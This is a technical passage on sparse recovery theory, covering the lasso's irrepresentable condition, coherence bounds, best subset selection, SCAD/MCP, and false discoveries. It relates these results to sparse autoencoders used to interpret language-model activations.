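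The lasso's mistake is also milder than its failure at every $\lambda$ suggests. With a small penalty, $d_3$'s coefficient is about a twelfth the size of the others, so a modest cut-off would remove it. Refitting removes it completely, as long as $\lambda$ is below 0.7 and the right atoms are still in the support. With noise, refitting would leave $d_3$ with a small nonzero coefficient, so the cut-off would still be needed.

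### The irrepresentable condition

The value 1.2 decides the lasso's failure, and a short argument shows why. Let $W_S$ contain the true atoms and $s$ the signs of their coefficients. Suppose there is no noise and the lasso has selected exactly the right atoms. Shrinkage lowers their coefficients by $\lambda (W_S^\top W_S)^{-1} s$, which leaves a residual of $\lambda W_S (W_S^\top W_S)^{-1} s$. The lasso keeps a wrong atom $d_j$ at zero only if its inner product with this residual is no larger than $\lambda$. Dividing by $\lambda$ gives

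$$\left| d_j^\top W_S (W_S^\top W_S)^{-1} s \right| \le 1 \quad \text{for every wrong atom } d_j.$$

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, called this the irrepresentable condition because it limits how well the true variables can represent a wrong one. The penalty $\lambda$ cancels out, so tuning $\lambda$ can't repair a violation. The sizes of the true coefficients also cancel out, so doubling the strength of both features in the example would leave the value at 1.2.

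Zhao and Yu proved that if the value stays below 1 by a fixed margin, the lasso finds the right support and signs with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow. They also proved that, for a fixed set of variables, no choice of $\lambda$ achieves this if the condition fails. Both results are limits, so they are of little use for a single activation. *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* (Wainwright, 2006) gives a version for a single problem of any size. Without noise, the lasso has a solution with the right support and signs exactly when the condition above holds and every true coefficient is large enough to keep its sign after shrinkage.

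Whether the lasso succeeds depends on the signs of the coefficients. If the activation were $d_1 - d_2$, the two atoms' contributions to $d_3$ would cancel, the value would be 0, and the lasso would succeed. Zhao and Yu simulated nearly the same setup with 1,000 observations, building a third variable from two thirds of each true variable plus noise. When the true coefficients were 2 and 3, the value was 4/3, and the lasso selected the wrong variable first and never dropped it. When the coefficients were −2 and 3, the lasso could find the right support.

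With nonnegative codes, all the signs are positive, so any cancellation has to come from atoms with negative cosines. Nonnegativity also helps because only wrong atoms with values above +1 are a problem. A wrong atom with a value of −1.2, for example, could enter the code only with a negative coefficient, which the constraint forbids.

In another simulation, Zhao and Yu generated 100 random designs with 32 variables, 5 of which had real effects, and ran the lasso 1,000 times on each. The condition failed for 67 of the designs. When the value was below about 0.8, the lasso's range of solutions almost always included the right one, and when it was above about 1.3, it almost never did. The condition predicted success well in this simulation, which had very little noise, so it matters in practice as well as in the proof.

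Chaudhry and colleagues apply this theory to sparse autoencoders and write that the condition is "necessarily violated" in the overcomplete dictionaries of language models. That seems too strong. The condition depends on which atoms are active as well as on the dictionary, so the same dictionary can satisfy it on some inputs and violate it on others. With a single active atom, it holds in any dictionary without exact duplicates, however overcomplete, because the value is then the cosine between two atoms. It becomes harder to satisfy as more atoms become active and as the wrong atoms come to resemble their sum.

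### What low coherence guarantees

Checking the irrepresentable condition requires the true support, which nobody has for a real activation. A cruder guarantee needs only the coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. Donoho and Elad proved it in 2003, and Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, review it. If an activation has an exact code with

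$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

nonzero coefficients, then no other code that sparse, or sparser, reproduces it.

The proof uses the spark of the dictionary, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. If two different codes give the same activation, subtracting one from the other gives a combination of atoms that sums to zero, which must involve at least as many atoms as the spark. Two codes that each use fewer than half that many atoms therefore can't give the same activation. The spark is very hard to compute, but it is at least $1 + 1/\mu$, which gives the bound.

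Below the same bound, two fast methods also find this code. One minimises the L1 norm among all codes that reproduce the activation exactly, which is roughly the lasso with a vanishing penalty and no noise. The other is orthogonal matching pursuit, which refits all its coefficients after adding each atom. Tropp's *Greed is Good* gives a single sufficient condition that covers both methods. So if the dictionary's atoms overlap little enough, an exact count and L1 recover the same code when there is no noise.

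Bruckstein and colleagues warn that equal guarantees don't imply equal performance, since the two fast methods often behave differently in experiments. The bound is also very conservative. In the three-atom example, $\mu$ is 0.6 and the bound is 1.33, so the guarantee covers only one-atom codes. The true code has two atoms, yet it is the only exact code because the three atoms are linearly independent.

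### How many atoms the lasso can find

Worst-case guarantees treat every support as equally dangerous. Wainwright instead asked what happens for a typical random dictionary. In his setting, the entries of the dictionary are independent Gaussian values, the noise is also Gaussian, and the true coefficients aren't too small. In the notation used here, with $d$ dimensions and $m$ atoms, the lasso recovers the support of large problems with a probability approaching 1 if

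$$d > 2k\log(m - k) + k + 1,$$

and with a probability approaching 0 if $d$ falls below this value by any fixed proportion of the first term. The logarithm is natural.

The formula follows fairly directly from the irrepresentable condition. When the atoms are random and the noise is small compared with $\lambda$, the inner product of each wrong atom with the lasso's residual is roughly Gaussian with variance $\lambda^2 k/(d - k - 1)$. The largest of these $m - k$ inner products is about $\sqrt{2\log(m-k)}$ standard deviations from zero, and requiring it to stay below $\lambda$ gives the threshold.

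Wainwright checked the prediction with 128, 256 and 512 variables, averaging 200 trials at each setting. The success rate rose from near 0 to near 1 around the predicted point, more sharply in the larger problems. The formula also fits a result of Zhao and Yu. They drew random correlation matrices equivalent to 256 random atoms in 256 dimensions, for which the threshold is about 21 true atoms. The irrepresentable condition held for 19.5% of the matrices with 32 true atoms and for none with 64. *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (2008) proves the same threshold for random dictionaries in which most entries are zero.

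For a sense of scale, take activations with 2,304 entries, the width of Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B, and a dictionary of 32,768 atoms. The leading term of the formula then allows about 110 active atoms, and the full formula about 105. The other results give very different numbers for the same sizes:

| Guarantee | Dictionary | Method | Largest $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence bound | Random, with $\mu$ about 0.125 | Exhaustive search, exact L1 or orthogonal matching pursuit | 4 |
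| Coherence bound | Lowest coherence possible, about 0.020 | Exhaustive search, exact L1 or orthogonal matching pursuit | 25 |
| Lasso threshold | Random | Lasso, for a typical support | About 110 |
| Spark | Random | Exhaustive search without noise | 1,152 |

The last row follows because any 2,304 random atoms in 2,304 dimensions are linearly independent, so two different codes with up to 1,152 atoms each can't produce the same vector. Without noise, exhaustive search could therefore recover codes with about ten times as many atoms as the lasso threshold allows, but such a search is infeasible.

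These numbers are only an illustration. Learned atoms often form groups with similar directions, and a true atom and another close to it in direction can break the irrepresentable condition even when only a few atoms are active. Features that occur together may also have related directions, whereas the calculation assumes that the support is independent of the geometry. The theorem also doesn't cover nonnegative codes. For random atoms this hardly changes the threshold, because the largest of many random values is about as big as the largest absolute value. But in a learned dictionary with many positive cosines, nonnegative coefficients let the overlaps add up, as they do for $d_3$. A learned dictionary could therefore fail well below 110 active atoms, or succeed above it on some inputs.

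Wainwright (2007), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting*, asked how much better any method could do with noise. He analysed exhaustive search over all supports of size $k$, which is best subset selection with the right count. Suppose the noise and the dictionary's entries both have variance 1, and let $b$ be the smallest true coefficient. Exhaustive search succeeds if $d$ exceeds some constant times the larger of $k\log(m/k)$ and $\log(m-k)/b^2$. Every method fails if $d$ is below another constant times $\log(m/k)/b^2$.

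The comparison with the lasso depends on the share of atoms that are active. If the active atoms are a vanishing share of the dictionary and $b^2$ is about $1/k$, both limits are of order $k\log m$ for many sparsity levels, and so is the lasso's threshold. Exhaustive search can then improve on the lasso only by a constant factor. If the active atoms are a fixed share of the dictionary and the coefficients are not too weak, exhaustive search needs a number of dimensions proportional to $m$, and the lasso needs about $\log m$ times as many. An autoencoder with 110 of 32,768 atoms active, or 0.3%, looks more like the first case. So if its dictionary were random and its weakest features were close to the noise, L1 would do only a little worse than exhaustive search.

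### What best subset selection needs instead

Real dictionaries aren't random, so the more relevant comparison is for atoms that overlap. Guo, Zhu and Fan (2020), in *Best subset selection is robust against design dependence*, found a condition that is sufficient and nearly necessary for best subset selection with the right count. For each wrong set $T$ of $k$ atoms, take the part of the noiseless signal $Wz^*$ that the atoms in $T$ can't fit, and divide its squared length by the number of wrong atoms in $T$. The smallest such value over all wrong sets is, up to a scaling by the number of observations, what they call the identifiability margin:

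$$\tau = \min_{T \ne S,\ |T| = k} \frac{\|(I - P_T)\,Wz^*\|_2^2}{|T \setminus S|},$$

where $P_T$ projects onto the span of the atoms in $T$. Best subset selection recovers the support with high probability if $\tau$ exceeds a constant times $\sigma^2 \log m$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. In the three-atom example each rival pair contains one wrong atom and leaves an error of 0.4375, so $\tau = 0.4375$. Without noise, any positive margin is enough.

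This condition differs from the lasso's irrepresentable condition in two useful ways. First, its margin grows with the square of the coefficients, so a large coefficient can compensate for a true atom's similarity to a wrong one. The irrepresentable condition doesn't depend on coefficient size. Second, similarity among the wrong atoms doesn't make recovery harder. Guo and colleagues give an example with 100 variables, where the 98 wrong ones are correlated with one another but not with the two true ones. As that correlation approaches 1, an earlier condition for L0 methods requires ever stronger signals, but theirs doesn't change. In an autoencoder, a cluster of near-duplicate atoms therefore shouldn't affect recovery for an input that uses none of them.

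A near-duplicate of a true atom can easily be mistaken for it. Suppose an active atom has a coefficient of 1, its near-duplicate has a cosine of 0.95 with it, and both are perpendicular to the other active atoms. Swapping one for the other leaves a squared error of $1 - 0.95^2$, or about 0.1, so a little noise can make the near-duplicate fit better. Guo and colleagues also prove that best subset selection fails with high probability when the margins for swapping out one particular true atom are all too small, provided that enough of the wrong atoms differ from one another.

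Best subset selection doesn't always beat the lasso. In one counterexample, there are four variables, two of them true, but the other two can also produce the response exactly. Both pairs have the same count, so best subset selection can't distinguish them, while the lasso picks the true pair because its coefficients have the smaller L1 norm. If the other pair had been the true one, the lasso would have been wrong. The other pair needs a negative coefficient, so an autoencoder with nonnegative codes would rule it out, and best subset selection would also find the true pair.

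The theorem assumes that $k$ equals the number of true atoms. If $k$ is too large, exact recovery is impossible, but Guo and colleagues show that the selected set still contains every true atom if the margin, now taken over larger rival sets, is big enough. The further $k$ exceeds the true number, the stronger the features have to be. If $k$ is too small, the selected set must miss some true atoms, and the example with $k = 1$ shows that the atoms it does include can also be wrong.

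### How SCAD and MCP avoid the condition

The lasso can select wrong atoms because shrinking the true coefficients leaves a residual that those atoms can fit. SCAD and MCP don't shrink coefficients above $\gamma\lambda$. If every true coefficient is that large and there is no noise, the true code leaves no residual for wrong atoms to fit.

In the three-atom example with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 7$, the MCP stops growing at 0.7, below the true coefficients of 1. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the atoms is 0.15, which is larger than $1/\gamma$, so the whole problem is convex and has a single solution. That solution is exactly 1, 1, 0, and SCAD with $\gamma = 8$ gives the same one. The lasso with the same $\lambda$ includes $d_3$.

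If the true coefficients in this example were 0.15 instead of 1, the MCP with the same settings would wrongly return $d_3$ alone, because it treats small coefficients almost as the lasso does. Best subset selection with $k = 2$ would still find the right pair.

Loh and Wainwright (2014), in *Support recovery without incoherence*, proved a general version. They assume random data with at least a constant times $k \log m$ observations, and they cap the L1 norm of the code. Their proof needs a form of the irrepresentable condition that covers all sign patterns for penalties that never become completely flat, but not for SCAD and MCP. With high probability, the problem then has only one stationary point (a place where a gradient-based solver can come to rest), so it has no bad local minima, the usual worry with nonconvex penalties. That point is the least-squares fit using only the true atoms.

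Two requirements replace the irrepresentable condition. The smallest true coefficient must exceed $\gamma\lambda$ plus further terms for shrinkage and noise, and the penalty's curvature ($1/\gamma$ for the MCP, $1/(\gamma - 1)$ for SCAD) must be smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of the variables' covariance matrix. When variables are similar, this eigenvalue is small, so $\gamma$ must be large, which raises the minimum size of the true coefficients. A learned dictionary can meet the curvature requirement only on small sets of atoms, as in Zhang's theory of the MCP, and near-duplicate atoms violate even this weaker version. Loh and Wainwright note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that the method worked in many simulations where the curvature condition failed.

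### The cost of exact search

Best subset selection has the weakest requirements on the dictionary, but it is the slowest method. Solvers that rule out most supports without trying them have improved a lot. Guo and colleagues cite one from 2016 that finds nearly optimal subsets within minutes for problems with hundreds of observations and thousands of variables. That is fast enough for a medical dataset but far too slow for an autoencoder, which needs a new solution for each of its millions of activations.

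The theorem of Guo and colleagues also covers any set of $k$ atoms whose error is close enough to the lowest error, so finding the exact optimum isn't strictly necessary. The tolerance is proportional to the margin. In the noiseless three-atom example, any pair with an error below 0.4375 must be the right pair.

They also studied iterative hard thresholding, a fast algorithm that repeatedly adds promising atoms, refits, and drops the ones with the smallest coefficients. It resembles the solver from which Makhzani and Frey derived TopK. It is guaranteed to fit as well as the best set of $k$ atoms if it can keep at least $4\kappa^2 k$ of them, where $\kappa$ compares the largest and smallest eigenvalues over limited sets of atoms. A single pair of atoms with a cosine of 0.9 makes $\kappa$ at least 19, so the guarantee would require keeping at least 1,444 atoms for every true one. This requirement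 is probably far too pessimistic, since the algorithm did well in their simulations when it kept 50 or 100 variables and 50 were true.

In the worst case, fast methods have larger error than exhaustive search. *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression* (Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan, 2014) measures this gap by prediction error, the average squared difference between the true noiseless signal and its reconstruction. For best subset selection, which searches exhaustively, this error is at most a constant times $\sigma^2 k \log m / d$ for any dictionary. For a lasso cut down to its $k$ largest coefficients, the known bound is larger by a factor of $1/\rho^2$. The restricted eigenvalue $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 0 when some nearly sparse combination of atoms almost cancels out.

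They then proved that polynomial-time methods returning at most $k$ atoms cannot avoid this factor. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, slightly stronger than the assumption that P differs from NP, there are dictionaries on which every such method has an error nearly as large as the lasso's bound. Earlier hardness proofs allowed the dictionary to depend on the algorithm, but this proof uses the same dictionary for all of these methods.

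The result concerns prediction, not finding the right atoms. Two identical atoms make $\rho$ zero without harming the best possible reconstruction, but no method can determine which of the two is active. The hard dictionaries are also constructed for the proof, and nothing suggests that training produces similar ones. Still, the gap in the result is between exhaustive search and all fast methods, not between exact-count sparsity and L1. Keeping the $k$ largest entries of $W^\top x$ is also fast, so the lower bound applies to it as well as to the lasso.

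## Theorems and simulations on false discoveries and noise

A trained autoencoder probably never achieves exact recovery on a real activation, so it is more useful to measure how many wrong atoms a method selects along with the right ones, and how noise changes that number. Statisticians do this with two proportions. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of selected atoms that are wrong, or 1 minus the precision. The true positive proportion (TPP), also called power or recall, is the share of true atoms that the method selects.

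### Early mistakes on the lasso path

As $\lambda$ falls from a high value toward zero, the lasso's code changes from empty to dense. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, found that wrong atoms can enter the code before all the true ones have, even in conditions that look ideal. They generated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent Gaussian variables, gave 200 of the variables a coefficient of 4, and added noise with a variance of 1. The signal had about 3,200 times the variance of the noise, and ranking the variables by their ordinary least-squares coefficients put all 200 true ones at the top.

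The lasso did much worse. Over 100 runs, it selected only about 32 true variables on average before its first wrong one. By the time it had selected all 200 true variables, an average of 15% of its selections were wrong. The experiment had no correlated variables or weak effects, which people usually blame for such errors.

The theorem behind the experiment covers problems in which the numbers of dimensions, atoms and active atoms all grow in proportion. Let $\delta = d/m$ be the number of dimensions per atom and $\varepsilon = k/m$ the share of atoms that are active. If the dictionary's entries are independent Gaussian values, then at any point on the path with power $u$ the FDP is at least

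$$q^*(u) = \frac{2(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(-t)}{2(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(-t) + \varepsilon u},$$

up to an error that vanishes in large problems. (The theorem leaves out the very end of the path, where $\lambda$ approaches zero.) Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $t$ is a threshold that depends on $\delta$, $\varepsilon$ and $u$. The term $2\Phi(-t)$ is the chance that pure Gaussian noise lands more than $t$ standard deviations from zero, which is how a wrong atom gets into the code. At full power, $t$ is the largest solution of

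$$2(1-\varepsilon)\left[(1+t^2)\,\Phi(-t) - t\,\phi(t)\right] + \varepsilon(1+t^2) = \delta,$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density.

The limit is the same with and without noise, and choosing $\lambda$ after looking at the data doesn't avoid it. It is also a best case, which the lasso reaches at full power when all the true coefficients are very large compared with $\lambda$. If there are too many active atoms for the number of dimensions, the lasso can't reach full power. With $\delta = 0.3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.15$, for example, it can find at most 68% of the true atoms.

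The formula gives very different results at different levels of sparsity:

| Dimensions | Atoms | Active atoms | Lowest FDP at full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |
| 768 | 3,072 | 60 | 2.9% |
| 2,304 | 32,768 | 110 | 0.2% |
| 2,304 | 32,768 | 200 | 16% |

The last two rows use the width of Gemma 2 2B. With 110 active atoms the limit is negligible, which agrees with the lasso threshold of about 110 from Wainwright's formula. With 200 active atoms it is about 39 wrong atoms. Early false discoveries are therefore a serious problem for dense codes but a small one for very sparse codes, as long as the dictionary resembles a random one.

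Su and colleagues simulated the first row. Without noise, the lasso recovered the support perfectly in 75% of runs, and its average FDP at full power was 1.7%, close to the formula's value. Adding noise with a variance of 1 raised the average to 13.4%, even though each true coefficient was about 9.3. The best-case FDP can therefore be far too low when there is even a little noise.

### Shrinkage as a source of noise

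The lasso makes these mistakes even without noise because shrinkage has an effect similar to noise. Suppose every true coefficient equals $M$ and the lasso has selected about half of them, which happens when $\lambda$ is roughly as large as $M$. The inner product of a wrong atom with what shrinkage leaves in the residual is approximately Gaussian, with standard deviation proportional to $\lambda$. Some of these inner products therefore exceed $\lambda$, and their atoms are likely to enter the code.

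Stronger features don't help, because a larger $M$ requires a larger $\lambda$ at the same point on the path, and the leftover signal grows with it. The irrepresentable condition describes the same effect for one wrong atom at a time. Here, many true atoms each leave a small amount of signal unexplained, and the sum acts like random noise when correlated with the wrong atoms. If only a few atoms are active, the sum is too small to matter.

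Exact selection avoids the problem. Su and colleagues proved that if $\varepsilon < \delta$ and all true coefficients equal $M$, the FDP of an L0 penalty with a suitable $\lambda$ approaches 0 and its power approaches 1 as $M$ grows. They expected the same of SCAD and the MCP but did not prove it.

The L0 result depends on searching over supports. Su and colleagues also analysed marginal regression, which ranks variables by their inner products with the response, and found that it has the same weakness as the lasso. Without noise, the inner product has mean $M$ for a true atom and 0 for a wrong one, but in both cases its standard deviation is $M\sqrt{(k-1)/d}$, because the other active atoms overlap at random with the atom being scored. A TopK autoencoder with tied weights ranks atoms in the same way.

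For 60 equally strong features and 3,072 random atoms in 768 dimensions (the sizes in the second row of the table), the standard deviation is $0.28M$. The 60 largest inner products belong to about 49 true atoms and 11 wrong ones. A lasso with a weak penalty would return all 60 true atoms and about 2 wrong ones, whose coefficients would be about as small as $\lambda$, so a cut-off would remove them. In this example, the lasso finds a truer support than a one-pass rule with the correct count, and only an exhaustive search with that count would match the lasso with a cut-off. A trained encoder has free weights and may do better than the tied one, but fixing the count doesn't by itself prevent false discoveries.

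### How noise changes the best penalty

With real noise, shrinkage helps as well as hurts, because it also shrinks the part of each coefficient that comes from noise. Wang, Weng and Maleki (2017), in *Which Bridge Estimator Is the Best for Variable Selection?*, worked out when it helps more than it hurts. A bridge estimator uses the penalty $\lambda\sum_j |z_j|^q$. Setting $q = 1$ gives the lasso, and $q = 2$ gives ridge regression, which shrinks every coefficient but sets none to zero. To select variables from any of these estimates, Wang et al. set coefficients below a cut-off to zero in a second step.

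They proved, again for independent Gaussian variables and proportional growth, that the estimator with the smaller mean squared error in its coefficients never has a higher FDP at the same power. This assumes that each $\lambda$ minimises that error and that the cut-off sets the power. The best $\lambda$ for estimating the coefficients is then also the best for selecting variables, and selection rules can be compared by their estimation errors.

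When the noise is very large, ridge regression performs best, though all the estimators are then barely better than a code of all zeros. Ridge regression's improvement over that code falls in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, while the lasso's falls exponentially in $\sigma^2$. The lasso performs best when the noise is small. It also performs best when active atoms are very rare and their coefficients are well above $\sigma\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, but below that level other penalties can be slightly better.

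A penalty that produces no zeros can therefore be the best first step toward finding a sparse support. The second step, applying a cut-off, also helps the lasso. In an example with $\delta = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the lasso with a cut-off had a lower FDP than the plain lasso at the same power, and the difference grew as the noise fell. Much of the lasso's trouble with false discoveries thus comes from treating every nonzero coefficient as a selection.

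These results cover only $q \ge 1$, which excludes exact counts. *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes best subset selection. Earlier theory compared methods by their worst error over all codes with at most $k$ nonzero coefficients. Best subset selection and the lasso both achieve the best possible order of growth for this error, $\sigma^2 k\log(m/k)$, so the theory could not explain why they perform so differently in simulations. The worst case always occurs when the features are strong, so this comparison does not show how the methods behave when features are weak.

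Ghosh and colleagues therefore limited the typical size of a true coefficient to $\tau$ and defined the signal-to-noise ratio as $\mu = \tau/\sigma$. This is a ratio for one coefficient, whereas most simulations use the ratio of the total signal variance to the noise variance. They found three regimes:

| Regime | Size of $\mu$ | Method with the lowest worst-case error | Best subset with the correct $k$ |
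|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Approaches 0 | Ridge regression | Far from optimal |
| Moderate | Grows, but more slowly than $\sqrt{\log(m/k)}$ | A form of elastic net (nearly optimal) | Far from optimal |
| High | Grows faster than $\sqrt{\log(m/k)}$ | A rule that switches between best subset and the lasso | Optimal order of growth |

"Far from optimal" means that the ratio of best subset selection's error to the best achievable error grows without limit. In a rough calculation, the largest $k$ noise values among $m$ atoms are each about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(m/k)}$. In the low and moderate regimes this exceeds the true coefficients, so best subset selection picks mostly noise and keeps it at full size, for a squared error of about $2\sigma^2 k\log(m/k)$. A code of all zeros has an error of only $k\tau^2$, which is much smaller. Using the correct $k$ increases the error here, because the method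 has to select $k$ atoms even when it can't identify any of the true ones.

The estimator for the moderate regime computes the inner product of each variable with the response, soft-thresholds the results and rescales them in a single pass. The encoder of an L1 autoencoder with tied weights and equal biases does the same, apart from the rescaling. The theorem shows that one pass with heavy shrinkage can be nearly the best possible estimate when features are fairly weak. It concerns coefficient error with independent variables, so it doesn't show that such an encoder finds the right support.

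In simulations with 75 observations and 75 or 150 variables, Ghosh and colleagues used best subset selection only where the solver could prove its answer was optimal. Best subset selection had the lowest error at very high signal-to-noise ratios but got worse quickly as the ratio fell. At lower ratios the elastic net performed best, followed by ridge regression.

### Why two simulation studies disagreed

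For decades, statisticians could solve best subset selection exactly only for problems with up to about 30 variables. In 2016, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder tested it with a much faster solver. In their simulations, best subset selection consistently predicted better than the lasso and forward stepwise selection, which adds the most helpful variable at each step.

Hastie and colleagues repeated the simulations over a wider range of conditions and got a different answer. They used ten signal-to-noise ratios (SNR, the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise) from 0.05 to 6, three levels of correlation between neighbouring variables and four patterns of coefficients, averaging ten runs for each combination. They chose each method's settings using a separate validation set. The table gives their results for a correlation of 0.35 between neighbours, with the nonzero true coefficients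 all equal to 1 and next to each other.

| Setting | Observations | Variables | True variables | SNR at which best subset overtakes the lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 10 | 5 | About 1.22 |
| Medium | 500 | 100 | 5 | About 0.42 |
| High-5 | 50 | 1,000 | 5 | No clear advantage up to 6 |
| High-10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | No clear advantage up to 6 |

Higher correlation usually moved the crossover to a higher SNR. The last two settings have 10 to 20 variables per observation, similar to the 14 atoms per dimension in an autoencoder with 32,768 atoms and 2,304 dimensions. But these settings are far smaller problems, and the solver usually ran out of time on them.

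The disagreement arose mainly from the SNRs tested. Bertsimas and colleagues had used values from about 2 to 10, where best subset selection does well, but not the low values that favour the lasso. Forward stepwise selection had done badly because they chose its number of variables with AIC, a formula that trades fit against model size. When the number was chosen with a validation set instead, forward stepwise performed about as well as best subset selection.

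The limit on solver time, by contrast, worked against best subset selection. Hastie and colleagues allowed 3 minutes for each subset size, whereas Bertsimas and colleagues had allowed 15 minutes for problems with 100 variables and 66 minutes for the largest ones. In the last two settings, the solver proved its answer optimal for fewer than 2 of the 50 subset sizes on average, so some of best subset selection's poor results may be due to the solver. According to Mazumder's *Discussion of "Best Subset, Forward Stepwise or Lasso?"* (2020), the published version, *Best Subset, Forward Stepwise or Lasso?* (2020), used a limit of 30 minutes. Its conclusions are slightly different, with best subset selection now generally winning at "very high" SNR and in certain cases also beating forward stepwise selection.

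In both versions, the relaxed lasso ranked first overall. The validation set determined how much of the lasso's shrinkage the relaxed lasso kept. At low SNR, it kept most of the shrinkage and matched the lasso. At high SNR, it removed the shrinkage and predicted as well as best subset selection in the first version and nearly as well in the second.

Best subset selection does badly at low SNR because its search adapts to the noise. Effective degrees of freedom measure how closely a fit follows the noise in its data. For the lasso, they equal the expected number of selected variables. For best subset selection, they can be far higher than the number of selected variables, $k$, because the method uses the data to choose among all possible supports as well as to estimate $k$ coefficients. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* points out that, in the extreme case where no variable has any effect,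 best subset selection picks the support of size $k$ that fits the noise best, which is also the one that predicts worst.

### Exact counts with shrinkage

That paper's remedy keeps the count limit and adds an L1 or L2 shrinkage penalty. This allows the number of selected variables and the amount of shrinkage to be set separately, whereas the lasso controls both with one setting. In an example with 40 observations and 60 variables, five of them real, best subset selection alone predicted best at high SNR but poorly at low SNR, while the combined method was competitive at both. The lasso models with the best predictions averaged 10.6 to 19.9 variables, two to four times the true number.

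Mazumder reports results for a faster method called L0Learn, which combines an L0 penalty with shrinkage and looks for good solutions without proving them optimal. On three large datasets, it predicted about as well as the lasso with far fewer variables:

| Dataset | Observations | Variables | Lasso: error | Lasso: variables kept | L0 with L2: error | L0 with L2: variables kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
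| Synthetic | 200 | 1,000,000 | 4.55 | 185 | 4.64 | 11 |
| Amazon reviews | 2,500 | 175,000 | 0.0511 | 256 | 0.0518 | 37 |
| US Census | 5,000 | 56,000 | 61.3 | 222 | 60.7 | 15 |

SCAD and the MCP received less attention in this debate. Hastie and colleagues left them out of the first version of their study and expected them to fall between the lasso and best subset selection. That expectation is reasonable, given how these penalties treat small and large coefficients, but it is weaker evidence than the direct comparisons of the other methods. The published version included SparseNet, a related method that moves gradually between L1 and L0, but only in the supplement.

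### Good predictions with the wrong variables

Almost all these scores measure prediction. In the first version of their study, Hastie and colleagues counted the selected variables but did not check whether they were the right ones. They noted there that a score for support recovery might rank the methods differently.

Mazumder describes simulations that checked whether each method recovered the full support, the set of true variables. In one design, the correlation between variables was 0.5 for neighbours and fell with distance, and L0 methods began to recover the full support at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about 6. In the other, every pair of variables had a correlation of 0.4, and L0 methods needed an SNR of about 100. The lasso and the relaxed lasso failed to recover the full support in both designs. At very high SNR, all the methods predicted about equally well, so prediction error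 no longer showed which methods had found the true variables.

Much of this comes from how researchers tune the lasso. Good predictions at high SNR require little shrinkage, so tuning on a validation set selects a small $\lambda$, which also lets in many wrong variables. Their coefficients are small and barely affect the predictions, but each one counts as a false discovery. Mazumder tuned every method for prediction, so the lasso's failure doesn't show that its larger coefficients belonged to the wrong variables. Wang and colleagues' theorem suggests that a cut-off on coefficient size would have removed many of the errors, at least when the variables are weakly correlated.

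At low SNR, the lasso can also be better than best subset selection at finding the true variables. Chen, Taeb and Bühlmann (2020), in *A Look at Robustness and Stability of ℓ1- versus ℓ0-Regularization*, tested how stable each method's selections were. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2020), in *Rejoinder*, repeated that test with the relaxed lasso. At low SNR, both the lasso and the relaxed lasso selected the true variables more reliably than best subset selection, and the relaxed lasso made far fewer false discoveries than the lasso. The lasso and relaxed lasso select the same variables at the same $\lambda$, but the relaxed lasso shrinks coefficients less, so it can predict well at a larger $\lambda$, where fewer wrong variables have entered.

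The same distinction applies to autoencoders. Choosing $\lambda$ or $k$ to increase explained variance may favour codes with extra atoms that slightly improve reconstruction but match no active feature.

### Where autoencoders fall on the SNR scale

If the noise is independent of the signal, the best possible prediction explains a share $R^2 = \text{SNR}/(1 + \text{SNR})$ of the variance. Solving for the SNR gives

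$$\text{SNR} = \frac{R^2}{1 - R^2},$$

which makes it possible to place an autoencoder on the same scale as the simulations. The ratio for a single coefficient, $\mu$, follows from $\text{SNR} = k\mu^2/d$ if the atoms are nearly perpendicular and the noise is equally strong in every dimension. The last column of this table assumes 100 active atoms in 2,304 dimensions.

| Explained variance | SNR | $\mu$ for a typical coefficient |
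|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| 0.76 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 14.4 |

These values are high for regression. Hastie and colleagues considered an explained variance of 0.5 rare for noisy observational data and called 0.86 "unheard of", although Mazumder pointed to marketing and retail applications with 0.7 to 0.9 or more. All three SNRs are above the crossovers in the low and medium settings, and the last is beyond the range Hastie and colleagues tested. For a dictionary of 32,768 atoms, $\sqrt{\log(m/k)}$ is about 2.4, so a typical feature would be in the high regime of Ghosh and colleagues, where exact selection has its best chance. But the largest noise values would be about $3.4\sigma$, so at an explained variance of 0.66, a feature with half the typical strength would be hard to distinguish from noise.

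The conversion is unreliable, though, because an autoencoder's residual isn't independent noise. The simulations by Choi and colleagues had no noise, so the true SNR was infinite and the entire residual came from the autoencoders' own errors. Yet their L1 autoencoder explained 66% of the variance, which converts to an SNR of 1.9, and their TopK autoencoder explained 40%, which converts to 0.67.

The conversion can also overstate the SNR, because an autoencoder computes its code from the same activation it reconstructs, while in regression researchers measure prediction on new observations. Suppose an activation of 2,304 entries is pure noise. Choosing the 100 atoms with the largest inner products from 32,768 random ones, then refitting their coefficients, would explain about 30% of its variance. That converts to an SNR of about 0.4, although there is no signal.

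A real residual probably contains several kinds of error. Shrinkage leaves part of each active feature in the residual, and slightly wrong atoms leave errors that grow with the strength of their features. Features that the dictionary lacks or the encoder fails to detect also end up there, and each points in the same direction every time it occurs.

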